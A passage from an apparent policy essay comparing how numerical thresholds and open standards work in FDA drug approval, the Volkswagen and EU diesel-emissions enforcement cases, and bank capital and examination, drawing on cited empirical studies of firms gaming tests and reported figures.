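The political fight that autumn concerned safety data, not the 50 per cent threshold. The FDA wanted companies to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose before seeking emergency authorisation, which would make authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely. Deccan Herald's *How the USFDA stood up to Donald Trump* reports that on 23 September President Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, angrily telephoned the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, about the plan. The same day, Trump told reporters, "We may or may not approve it".

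The White House could intervene because the document was guidance. The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines* attributed this power partly to an October 2019 executive order. On 6 October the FDA disclosed the two-month recommendation anyway in briefing papers for its vaccine advisers, and the guidance itself came out within hours. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* reported that the administration had given way, though Trump called the new rules "Just another political hit job!" Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November.

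An efficacy threshold in guidance is therefore easier for politicians to block than one in a statute or regulation. But the block had limited effect, because companies still needed the FDA's permission and its staff could look for two months of data when they reviewed an application. An agency that had to prove a violation could not have relied on an unpublished expectation this way, as the FCC learned in the *Fox* case.

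### How often the result and the decision differ

James Johnston and colleagues examined 210 drugs that the FDA approved between 2018 and 2021. Craven (2023) reported in *10% of FDA approved drugs since 2018 had pivotal trials that missed primary endpoints* that 21 of them had missed at least one primary endpoint in a pivotal trial (one intended to support approval). These 21 drugs had 74 primary endpoints in total and missed 27. In 13 of the 21 cases the FDA pointed to success in another pivotal trial, so the results were often mixed. The other eight drugs made up about 4 per cent of the sample. In seven cases the agency relied partly on a favourable analysis that the company devised after seeing the data, a practice that naming endpoints in advance should prevent.

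The study covers only approved drugs, so it can't show what share of drugs that miss an endpoint are approved. The rate in Japan looks similar for one endpoint, survival. *Impact of Japanese Subpopulation Data and Overall Survival in Pivotal Trials* found that in seven of 165 cancer drug approvals, the trial had failed to show longer survival as a primary endpoint. Japanese regulators considered other outcomes, such as how long the cancer took to progress, and restricted the approved use in four of the seven cases.

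Success on an endpoint doesn't guarantee approval. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, studied 302 applications for new drugs submitted from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half at the first attempt. Of the 151 drugs it initially turned down, 20 had beaten a placebo but seemed less effective than standard treatment, and 20 had unsatisfactory endpoints, for instance in cancer trials that showed slower progression but not longer survival. These groups may overlap because some applications had several deficiencies.

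Many of these refusals reflected doubt about a drug rather than proof that it failed. Sacks and colleagues noted that the FDA often lacked satisfactory information to decide whether a drug was safe and effective. Companies later submitted better applications and won approval for 71 of the 151 drugs, after a median delay of 435 days.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's approval of aducanumab, its most disputed in recent years, shows how much discretion trial results leave the agency. Biogen developed the drug to treat Alzheimer's disease by removing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 the company stopped both pivotal trials after an interim analysis predicted that neither would show slower decline on a clinical dementia scale. A later analysis with more data found a modest benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's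 eleven outside advisers voted against treating the favourable trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, and the other was uncertain.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 by changing the endpoint it used to judge success. Wonder (2023) notes in *US FDA approval of drugs not meeting pivotal trial primary outcomes (2018-2021)* that the agency relied on the reduction in amyloid, an exploratory surrogate measure. It used accelerated approval, which allows drugs for serious conditions to be approved on a surrogate endpoint that is only reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to verify that benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, so the dispute was about whether removing it would help patients, which could not be resolved by applying any significance level.

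Biogen had until 2030 to finish its confirmatory trial. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was giving up the drug and ending the study. Medicare's decision probably limited the drug's use more than the FDA's conditions did.

This kind of flexibility is hard to predict. BrainStorm's cell therapy NurOwn, for the nerve disease ALS, also missed its primary endpoint, and the company pointed to better results among patients with milder disease. According to *Technical and regulatory challenges in cell therapy products*, the FDA considered that after-the-fact analysis inadequate, which contributed to the application's failure. The cases differ in their evidence, but a company could not have predicted from the usual significance level what kind of argument the agency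 would accept for a drug that missed its endpoint.

### Makena and the difficulty of withdrawal

Makena was a hormone injection intended to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, after a trial of 463 women. In that trial, 37 per cent of women given the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy, compared with 55 per cent of those given a placebo. The agency treated fewer early births as a predictor of healthier babies.

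The confirmatory trial took until 2019 and failed. Among about 1,700 women, 11 per cent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5 per cent on placebo, and their babies were no healthier. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. It argued that the trial had mostly enrolled women in Russia and Ukraine at lower risk than the American women in the first study. The objection had some merit, but it prolonged the dispute even though the trial had clearly missed both primary endpoints. At the hearing in October 2022, advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. Makena stayed on the market until the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023, four years after the trial failed.

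The legal test for withdrawal is close to the one for approval. The FDA can withdraw an ordinary approval if new information, considered with the earlier evidence, shows a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works. The main difference is that, unless the government finds an imminent hazard, the company can keep selling the drug during a hearing, so it gains from delay. Doctors and patients who believe in the drug may also oppose its removal.

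Makena's trial had clear endpoints and missed them, so a missing number is not the main obstacle here. Withdrawal is also sometimes faster. The FDA revoked its approval of Avastin for breast cancer in November 2011, eleven months after proposing to, even though Genentech fought to keep it. After the 1962 law, the FDA also reviewed thousands of older drugs and removed about a thousand products for lack of evidence, though this took nearly two decades. In *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973), the Supreme Court let the agency deny a hearing to companies that could not point to adequate trials, although Hynson itself had offered enough to get one. That history is strong evidence that a regulator does not need a fixed number, because the FDA could show that a required kind of trial did not exist without specifying how effective each drug had to be.

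### The 2022 reform of accelerated approval

In December 2022, Congress changed the law in response to slow confirmatory trials and slow withdrawals of approval. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The agency must specify the trial's conditions by the time it approves the drug, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies report progress about every six months. A company that fails to pursue the trial diligently now breaks the law. Previously, the FDA's main recourse was to threaten to withdraw approval.

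The reform also replaced the formal hearing with a shorter procedure. The FDA must explain its proposal, take public comments, and give the company a meeting and a written appeal. Congress did not define how bad a trial result must be to justify withdrawal, so the FDA must still judge whether a trial has verified a benefit. The FDA first used the procedure against Pepaxto, a cancer drug. It took less than eight months, from the proposal in July 2023 to the final decision in February 2024, compared with thirty months for Makena. But Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021, so it had less to gain from delay.

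### Changes to the evidence requirements in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently tightened some requirements and loosened others. In May 2025 it said it would expect new randomised trials before approving COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. In November its leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to very few patients, where ordinary trials may be impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the draft guidance that followed in February 2026.

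That month Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA's vaccine and biologics centre, and the commissioner, Martin Makary, announced that one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default for all drugs. They argued that modern biology provides other ways to check whether a drug works, and that a second trial adds little if both have the same flaws. In the earlier example with 100 working drugs in 1,000, requiring two trials would cut the share of successes that are false from one in five to fewer than one in a hundred. Confirmatory evidence would have to be strong to match that, and its strength is harder to quantify.

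The FDA had been moving this way for years, so the change is smaller than it sounds. According to *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, the share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from 81 per cent in 1995–1997 to 53 per cent in 2015–2017. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* found that 28 of the 49 new drugs approved in 2020 relied on one pivotal trial.

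The draft guidance of June 2026 detailed the policy, which allows either one ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence or one "highly persuasive" trial with weaker support from early studies. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify offering only one. If so, the agency has given up some bargaining power, even though the significance level and the statute are unchanged.

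Critics doubt the FDA will apply the policy consistently. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reported the view that the policy conflicts with recent rejections in which the agency demanded more evidence. Lawyers interviewed for STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* were unsure whether the agency could ignore the two-trial standard altogether, although one thought the statute might be flexible enough. Public comments on the draft were due by 22 September 2026.

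## The vehicle emissions record: laboratory limits and road driving

Regulators have less discretion over car emission limits than the FDA has over trial endpoints. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) bars national authorities from refusing, on emissions grounds, to approve a new type of car that meets the regulation and its limits, and requires them to stop the sale of new cars that do not. Yet in the best-known enforcement case in this field, against Volkswagen, the cars had passed the official test, and US regulators based the case on a ban that sets no numerical limit.

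### How a car gets approved

In Europe a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A technician puts a sample car on rollers in a laboratory and drives it through a fixed sequence of speeds, called a test cycle, while instruments collect the exhaust. Dividing the mass of each pollutant by the distance gives a result in milligrams per kilometre. The Euro 6 standard limits diesel cars to 80 mg/km of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help to form smog. Earlier standards allowed as much as 500, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The cycle in use until 2017 covered about 11 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a Euro 6 diesel could emit about 880 milligrams over the test and still pass. If the car passes, the national authority issues a certificate valid throughout the EU, and the manufacturer declares that each car it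 builds matches the approved type.

A fixed cycle makes results comparable and gives manufacturers the clear test procedure that Chrysler lacked in its seat-belt case. They also know the exact test conditions in advance. The old European test, for example, was run at 20 to 30 degrees Celsius.

The American system works in much the same way. Each model needs a "certificate of conformity" from the EPA before it can go on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016), manufacturers later test cars that are already in use, and the EPA tests a few dozen more each year at its own laboratory and can order a recall if problems appear. European rules also provided for checks on cars in use, but these repeated the laboratory test. On both continents, a car that could recognise the test could therefore pass nearly every official check.

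Legislators had foreseen this and banned defeat devices. The European Commission's *EU legislation on passenger car type approval and emissions standards* (2016) quotes the EU definition, which covers any element of design that senses things such as temperature or speed in order to change how the emission controls work. The full definition also requires the element to make those controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. An authority can prove a violation without measuring any particular quantity of pollution.

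### Three diesels on American roads

The Volkswagen case began with a small research project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, had seen reports that European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. It paid West Virginia University to find out whether the same was true in the United States, where the NOx limit was stricter, at about 43 mg/km. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, also ran two of the cars through the official test cycle in its laboratory.

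| Car | NOx on the official cycle | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 22 mg/km | 15 to 35 |
| B (Volkswagen) | 16 mg/km | 5 to 20 |
| C (BMW) | not among the two cars tested | at or below 1, but about 10 on hilly rural roads |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, since diesels usually emit more NOx after a cold start. Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. It averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so its equipment could clean the exhaust.

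Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. Their BMW results also show why a high road reading did not prove a violation. The car exceeded the limit tenfold on hills, but regulators did not accuse BMW of cheating. The limit applied to the official test cycle, which did not include climbing a mountain.

### The case against Volkswagen

Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. CARB tested recalled cars in 2015 and found that their emissions were still far too high. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only after the two agencies made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the readings. It made the admission on 3 September, and the EPA issued the notice on 18 September. CARB's joint press release with the EPA that day, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen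 of Clean Air Act Violations*, said that the software turned the emission controls fully on only during official testing, and that cars with such devices "cannot be certified".

The regulators then changed their methods. The EPA began testing all the 2015 and 2016 diesel cars on the US market and warned manufacturers to expect unfamiliar tests. CARB (2015) told Volkswagen in November that non-standard cycles had revealed the same pattern in two models with larger engines. One of them, a Touareg, also exceeded the numerical limit on the ordinary certification test.

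In January 2016 the Justice Department sued Volkswagen on the EPA's behalf. The four claims were that the company had sold cars that differed from their certified specifications, installed defeat devices, made required emission controls inoperative, and failed to disclose the software when it applied for certificates. None of the claims was for exceeding the NOx limit itself.

The maximum penalty was $37,500 per vehicle for selling a car without a valid certificate and $3,750 for installing a defeat device. For 590,000 cars, these come to about $22 billion and $2.2 billion respectively, or slightly less because lower maximums applied before 13 January 2009. Such totals are a poor guide to what a company will pay. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government once sued Toyota for $58 billion over environmental violations and settled for terms that included a $34 million penalty.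 But even a small chance of paying $22 billion gives a company good reason to settle, as the contest model predicts.

Regulators therefore compelled the fix through the ban on defeat devices and the certification rules. If the law had contained only the numerical limit, Volkswagen could have answered that most of its cars passed the test the law prescribed. The limit gave the researchers a figure to compare road emissions against and made the scale of the cheating easy to explain. But testing under a second set of conditions was more important for discovering the cheating, because the researchers could have compared Car A's road emissions with its own laboratory result without using the limit.

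The case is strong evidence that regulators can compel a fix without a numerical threshold, with two reservations. Volkswagen admitted the facts and settled, so no court had to decide whether the software was illegal. The American ban is also more precise than a duty to be "reasonable". In a second briefing, ICCT (2016) points out that US rules require manufacturers to disclose all software that adjusts the emission controls, whether or not they consider it a defeat device. This duty is a rule in Kaplow's terms, although it contains no number. If a manufacturer hides such software, regulators can prove the omission without first settling what the software is for.

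### Numbers in the remedy

The $14.7 billion settlement over the 2.0-litre cars took effect in October 2016. Volkswagen had to offer to buy back the cars or end their leases, put $2.7 billion into a trust for projects that reduce NOx, and invest $2 billion in zero-emission vehicles. It also had to remove from the road or modify 85 per cent of the affected cars by 30 June 2019, and pay $85 million for each percentage point it fell short. Stopping at 80 per cent would have cost $425 million, before a separate charge for missing the target in California. An order like this avoids the problem in *LabMD*, because a judge can check compliance by counting cars, without deciding what a reasonable recall is.

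The emission limit only partly shaped the remedy. The settlement acknowledged that no practical repair would bring the 2.0-litre cars fully back to the standard they were certified to without unacceptable delay or harm to how they worked. The regulators therefore let Volkswagen propose partial repairs and judged each one. CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* announced an early refusal in January 2016. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists several approvals between 2017 and 2018 and a refusal in September 2017 for Passats with manual gearboxes. Volkswagen had reason to keep proposing repairs because the alternative was to buy the cars back.

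Further settlements covered the 3.0-litre cars and penalties. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, along with $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims that included customs fraud.

### The same ban in Europe

Far more of the affected cars were in Europe, where the law contained almost the same prohibition. ICCT's *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (2016) compared the two texts and found that the exceptions used very similar wording, apart from an American one for emergency vehicles. Both systems also had a numerical limit on NOx. The contrast in outcomes must therefore have other causes, such as the American disclosure duty, the penalties per car and the EPA's control over access to the whole US market. In Europe the national authorities that approved cars were also responsible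 for enforcing the ban, so an authority that found a defeat device might have to admit that it had approved the car. Bank regulators in Boot and Thakor's model have a similar incentive, and they delay closures to protect their reputation.

In October 2015 Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) ordered a compulsory recall of about 2.4 million cars in Germany over the software that Volkswagen had admitted to using. Volkswagen's remedy was mostly to change the software, and it did not offer its European customers a general buyback.

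Until 2017, European authorities had no official way to fail a car for its emissions on the road, because no road test was prescribed. The regulation requires manufacturers to build cars that can comply "in normal use", which seems to include driving outside the laboratory, but without a road test that phrase had no measurable meaning.

### The road limits

The EU's on-road test, called the Real Driving Emissions test, uses portable instruments like those in the West Virginia study. The driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic, so the manufacturer cannot know the exact sequence of speeds in advance. DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the test, gives the formula for the limit:

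road limit = conformity factor × Euro 6 limit.

The conformity factor allows for errors in the portable instruments, and the first factor also gave manufacturers time to adapt. The table shows the diesel limit of 80 mg/km multiplied by each successive factor.

| Stage | Conformity factor | Road limit for NOx | Applied to new types of car from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2.1 | 168 mg/km | September 2017 |
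| Euro 6d, first version | 1.5 | 120 mg/km | replaced before its start date |
| Euro 6d, revised | 1.43 | 114.4 mg/km | January 2020 |
| Euro 6e | 1.10 | 88 mg/km | September 2023 |

A car that emitted 160 mg/km on the road, twice the laboratory limit, would have passed in 2018 but would fail today. DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments* reports that the latest reduction in the factor followed a 2021 review by the Joint Research Centre, and that the factor now serves only as a margin for measurement error. The early factors were still a great improvement on having no road limit, but they also let a manufacturer cite an official pass for a car that emitted twice the laboratory limit.

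Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the first two factors in court. They argued that the Commission had no right to adopt limits weaker than Euro 6, and that the new limits prevented them from banning such cars from their streets. The General Court of the European Union, the EU's lower court, announced in *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) that they had won. It held that the 80 mg/km limit applied to real driving as well as to the laboratory, and that only the legislature could change it because it was an essential part of the regulation. Even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, the court found this one so large that a road test could not show whether a car complied with Euro 6. To avoid a legal gap, it left the road limits in force for a transitional period, which an appeal extended.

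Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and in January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment. It held that the cities had no standing to sue because the regulation did not directly concern them: EU rules on approving new cars do not prevent a city from restricting local traffic (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2022). The Court did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to multiply the limit by 2.1. By then the dispute had lasted more than five years, and the 2.1 factor no longer applied to new cars.

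The cities' lawsuit illustrates how the rules for measuring compliance can weaken the protection a numerical threshold gives the public, a problem that has little to do with enforcement. Legislators set the limit at 80 mg/km, but an executive body used a regulation on test procedure to more than double it for road driving.

### Software that reduces exhaust cleaning in cold weather

The longest European dispute concerned a subtler kind of software, known as a thermal window. Many diesels send part of their exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and so produces less NOx. Manufacturers said that in cold air this leaves deposits that can clog valves, and they programmed the cars to reduce or stop it outside a set temperature range. The laboratory test took place well inside that range. A thermal window was easier to defend than Volkswagen's original software because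 it responds to the air temperature and does not have to recognise a test.

The manufacturers' defence depended on an exception in the European Union regulation that permits a defeat device if the need for it is "justified in terms of protecting the engine against damage or accident" and for the vehicle's safe operation. The regulation does not specify how severe, likely or imminent the damage must be. Manufacturers read the exception as covering gradual wear. On that reading, nearly any reduction in exhaust cleaning could qualify, because cleaning the exhaust tends to put some strain on the parts that do it.

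The KBA was slow to challenge this reading. A German government inquiry after the Volkswagen scandal found high NOx emissions in many other diesels, and officials doubted that engine protection justified all of the software responsible. In April 2016, instead of ordering a recall, the government announced that German manufacturers would voluntarily update about 630,000 cars. Some cars were updated fairly quickly, but the legal question remained unanswered and the manufacturers had much of the control over timing. In 2018 the KBA ordered compulsory recalls of Mercedes and Opel diesels for several kinds of emission software. Opel, which had agreed to a voluntary update two years earlier, asked an administrative court in Schleswig to suspend the order. The court refused in an interim ruling which, like the SeaWorld decision, counts against the strong claim, though an interim ruling is not a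 final judgment.

The Court of Justice began to define the exception in December 2020, when it held that a device qualifies only if it protects the engine from sudden damage that would endanger people in the car while driving. Ordinary clogging and ageing do not count. In July 2022 the Court applied this test to Volkswagen software that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Since much of Europe is colder than 15 degrees for a large part of the year, the software reduced cleaning in normal driving and was a defeat device. The Court added that even a device that met the safety test would be illegal if it had to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

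These rulings made the exception much more definite. "Most of the year" is nearly a numerical threshold, and a regulator can check it against weather records. The open wording eventually favoured enforcement, since the Court read it more strictly than many regulators had. But the regulation dates from 2007 and the first of these rulings from 2020. Manufacturers sold millions of cars with such software in between, and many of those cars are now scrapped or near the end of their lives. This delay strongly supports the weaker claim that open standards compel fixes later.

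The July 2022 software was part of the fix that followed the compulsory recall of 2015. Volkswagen removed the code that recognised the test, but the replacement included a thermal window, and the KBA approved it. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, challenged the approval for one Golf model, and the KBA argued that the group had no right to sue. In November 2022 the Court of Justice held that environmental groups must be able to challenge such approvals in national courts. Ten months earlier it had turned away the three cities, which had sued at EU level. In February 2023 the court in Schleswig ruled that the KBA should not have approved the Golf's software. A month later the Court of Justice held that buyers must also be able to claim compensation from a manufacturer if an illegal device has caused them a loss.

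Researchers have tried to set numerical thresholds for detecting prohibited defeat devices. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx* treats emissions above three or four times the limit in most tests as a sign that such a device is almost certainly present. This threshold is a reasonable trigger for an investigation and would help an authority choose which of hundreds of models to examine. It could not determine whether a car complies with the existing law, because a manufacturer may still argue that the exception covers its software, and a car can contain a defeat device while emitting less than three times the limit.

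In late 2026, more than eleven years after Volkswagen's admission, Deutsche Umwelthilfe was still in court over access to evidence. The group had sought files on more than 120 car models. On 27 November, it welcomed the Schleswig court's rejection of a suit by Mercedes and reported that documents on defeat devices must be disclosed (*DUH begrüßt Linie des Verwaltungsgerichts Schleswig*). Carmakers have had more success in Britain, where a court ruled for several large manufacturers in July 2026 (Kirby 2026, *UK/Gericht gibt Autokonzernen in Streit um Abschalteinrichtungen recht*).

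For newer cars the question matters less, because the road test covers temperatures down to −7 degrees, although the tester divides emissions from the coldest part of that range by 1.6. A car whose exhaust cleaning becomes much less effective at 5 degrees will probably fail the test, and the authority can then withhold approval without asking why the engineers wrote the software that way.

### Euro 7

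The next standard, Euro 7, applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. The Commission originally proposed widening the range of driving conditions in which a car must meet the limits. It also proposed ending conformity factors, reasoning that portable instruments had become accurate enough, according to a recital reproduced by Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. Several governments objected that the cost was out of proportion to the environmental benefit. In a compromise text, the Council of the European Union deleted the new test conditions for cars and vans and returned to the Euro 6e laboratory and road tests. The final agreement kept that change (Council of the European Union, 2023).

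Diesel cars may therefore still emit 80 mg/km of NOx, and petrol cars 60. Euro 7 includes smaller particles in the exhaust particle count than before, and it requires cars to meet the limits for longer, up to ten years or 200,000 kilometres with some allowance for ageing. It also limits brake dust for the first time, to 7 mg/km for most cars with an engine and 3 for battery-electric ones, and adds minimums for battery capacity. An electric car's battery must keep at least 80 per cent of its original capacity for five years or 100,000 kilometres, and 72 per cent for eight years or 160,000.

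Euro 7 keeps the Euro 6e road test, so manufacturers still know the range of temperature, altitude and driving style within which officials will measure their cars. Outside that range, authorities have to rely on the ban on manipulation and argue about the purpose of a car's software. Euro 7 also provides for limits on how fast tyres wear, but legislators left the values to later measures because no agreed test method existed when they adopted the regulation. Authorities can't fail a tyre under those provisions until both the method and the values are in place.

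## Statistical studies of how firms and regulators behave around a threshold

Research on thousands of cars, drug trials or bank examinations can give a better idea of how common conduct like Volkswagen's use of a defeat device is than one well-documented case can. Some researchers have tested whether firms game a number once it has legal consequences, and others have tested how much outcomes depend on the people who enforce the rules.

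### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

European carmakers published laboratory fuel-consumption ratings for years before any regulation or tax depended directly on them. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, calculated from the same laboratory test. It phased in the limit between 2012 and 2015. Several countries also began to tax cars according to the rating.

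Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with what drivers actually used. They had records from a Dutch fuel-card company covering 24 million usable fill-ups by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. Dividing the litres bought by the distance driven since the last fill-up gives road consumption, and the gap is

(road consumption − official rating) / official rating.

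The gap between rated and actual fuel consumption was around 12 per cent for the oldest models and almost 55 per cent for those released in 2014. A 2014 car rated at 3.8 litres per 100 kilometres would have used about 5.9. The increase was between 34 and 46 percentage points, depending on which other influences the researchers controlled for, such as the car's age and the distance driven. The gap grew at all ten of the brands with the most data. Cars did become more efficient, but about 65 per cent of the improvement in official ratings since the policy began was not matched on the road.

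Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, and the timing is persuasive because the gap was small and fairly stable until the rating had consequences. But Reynaert and Sallee had no unregulated cars for comparison. The limit applied to each manufacturer's whole fleet, no manufacturer met it when the EU announced it, and all of them had years to prepare. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which may affect the size of the gap more than its growth. Researchers also cannot tell from the gap alone whether a manufacturer specially prepared the test car or the engine simply performs best on the test cycle.

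Manufacturers could game the test by taping over the seams in the bodywork, removing side mirrors and over-inflating the tyres, and the rules did not expressly forbid submitting modified cars. An authority that noticed the gap between test results and performance on the road could not point to a failed test, because only the official result counted. Buyers may not have pressed for action either. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained on balance because gaming saved manufacturers money and kept prices down, although the extra emissions harmed everyone.

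### Trial results near the significance level

Drug trials fit Goodhart's prediction less well. If companies adjusted the results of failed trials to make them statistically significant, barely significant results would be unusually common. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for such a spike in 12,621 p-values for primary endpoints, from 4,977 trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They found none at the usual 5 per cent level, although earlier studies had found spikes in academic journals. They had first removed the results of one sponsor, Colgate Palmolive, which had entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently by mistake. Those entries alone would have created a substantial spike.

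The researchers did find a subtler irregularity in small companies' phase III trials, the large late-stage trials on which the FDA mainly relies. The number of results jumped at the significance level and stayed high beyond it. Companies would produce this pattern if they left some failed results unreported. Secondary endpoints, which are less important, showed no such jump, which suggests that the jump was related to the stakes.

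Significant results were also much more common in industry's phase III trials (70.6 per cent) than in its smaller phase II trials (45.7 per cent). Part of the increase is legitimate, because companies abandon drugs that do badly in phase II. To estimate that part, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition. The table divides the increase, in percentage points, into the part that abandoned drugs explain and the rest.

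| Sponsor | Increase from phase II to phase III | Explained by abandoned drugs | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 | 7.4 | 18.4 |

The unexplained increase is small enough to be chance for the largest companies but not for smaller ones, perhaps because smaller companies have less reputation to lose if someone exposes them. The calculation assumes that a drug's phase III result will, on average, resemble its phase II result. Some of the unexplained increase may be harmless because larger trials detect the same effect more easily, though that should also apply to large companies' trials.

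Adda and colleagues suggest that the registry lacks a spike partly because no journal editor selects its results. The FDA's discretion may be another reason, because moving a p-value from 0.051 to 0.049 gains a company less than it would under a binding pass mark. Adda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

Some numerical thresholds depend on figures that the regulated firm produces itself. Under rules recommended by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need against trading losses. A bank estimates its one-day "value at risk", the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Its requirement is then roughly

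k × √10 × one-day value at risk.

The √10 converts a one-day loss into a ten-day one. The multiplier k is 3 if the bank's losses exceeded its estimate no more than four times in the past year, and it rises to 4 if they did so ten or more times.

Suppose a bank's honest estimate is $50 million, which requires about $474 million of capital. If it reports $40 million instead, it needs only about $379 million today. The requirement would rise to $506 million only if markets later moved against the bank and its losses exceeded the reported estimate ten times. A bank that is short of capital now may well report the lower figure.

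*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks understate their trading risk when their capital falls, using quarterly data on 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. It counted breaches, which are days when a bank's trading loss exceeds its own estimate. An accurate estimate should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter however risky the trades are, so a higher rate points to understated risk. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the sample), it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 a quarter.

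Most of the breaches occurred in the 2007–2009 crisis, so another possible explanation is that the banks with the worst models also lost the most capital. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of the line between four and five breaches. A fifth breach brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier, which gives a bank with four a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of that penalty. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. This supports the incentive explanation, although banks with more past breaches may also have somewhat worse models.

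Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary lending. Among banks that had joined in the same loan, those with less capital reported lower risk. A capital threshold is therefore least reliable for the banks that are most important to catch, unless an examiner checks the figures behind it.

### Examiners who rate the same bank differently

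Examiners' judgements vary too. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered US banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. The schedule did not depend on the bank's condition, so a difference in ratings should reflect the examiner.

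Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who tended to raise them again. The difference appeared in all six parts of the rating but was largest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. This fits the weaker claim that enforcement is less certain without a number. It also suggests that numbers reduce disagreement without removing it, since examiners differed even about capital, where they had ratios to work from.

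State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies lacked money and staff. The commitment models predict leniency in bad times, because strictness hurts local borrowers most then. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of later jobs in the industry. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their failed banks' assets sold at bigger discounts. That link is weaker evidence than the rating comparison, because the rotation did not determine which states had lenient examiners.

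Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the rotation, and most were small. The results therefore provide little evidence of how examiners treat a bank that is in serious trouble, or one the size of Silicon Valley Bank.

### A district that lost its supervisors

The best statistical evidence against the strong claim comes from the relocation of a regulator's office. In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank responsible for savings and loans in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas for better transport links, not because of the condition of local lenders. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Two field supervisors remained to monitor almost 500 institutions, and normal supervision did not return for about two years.

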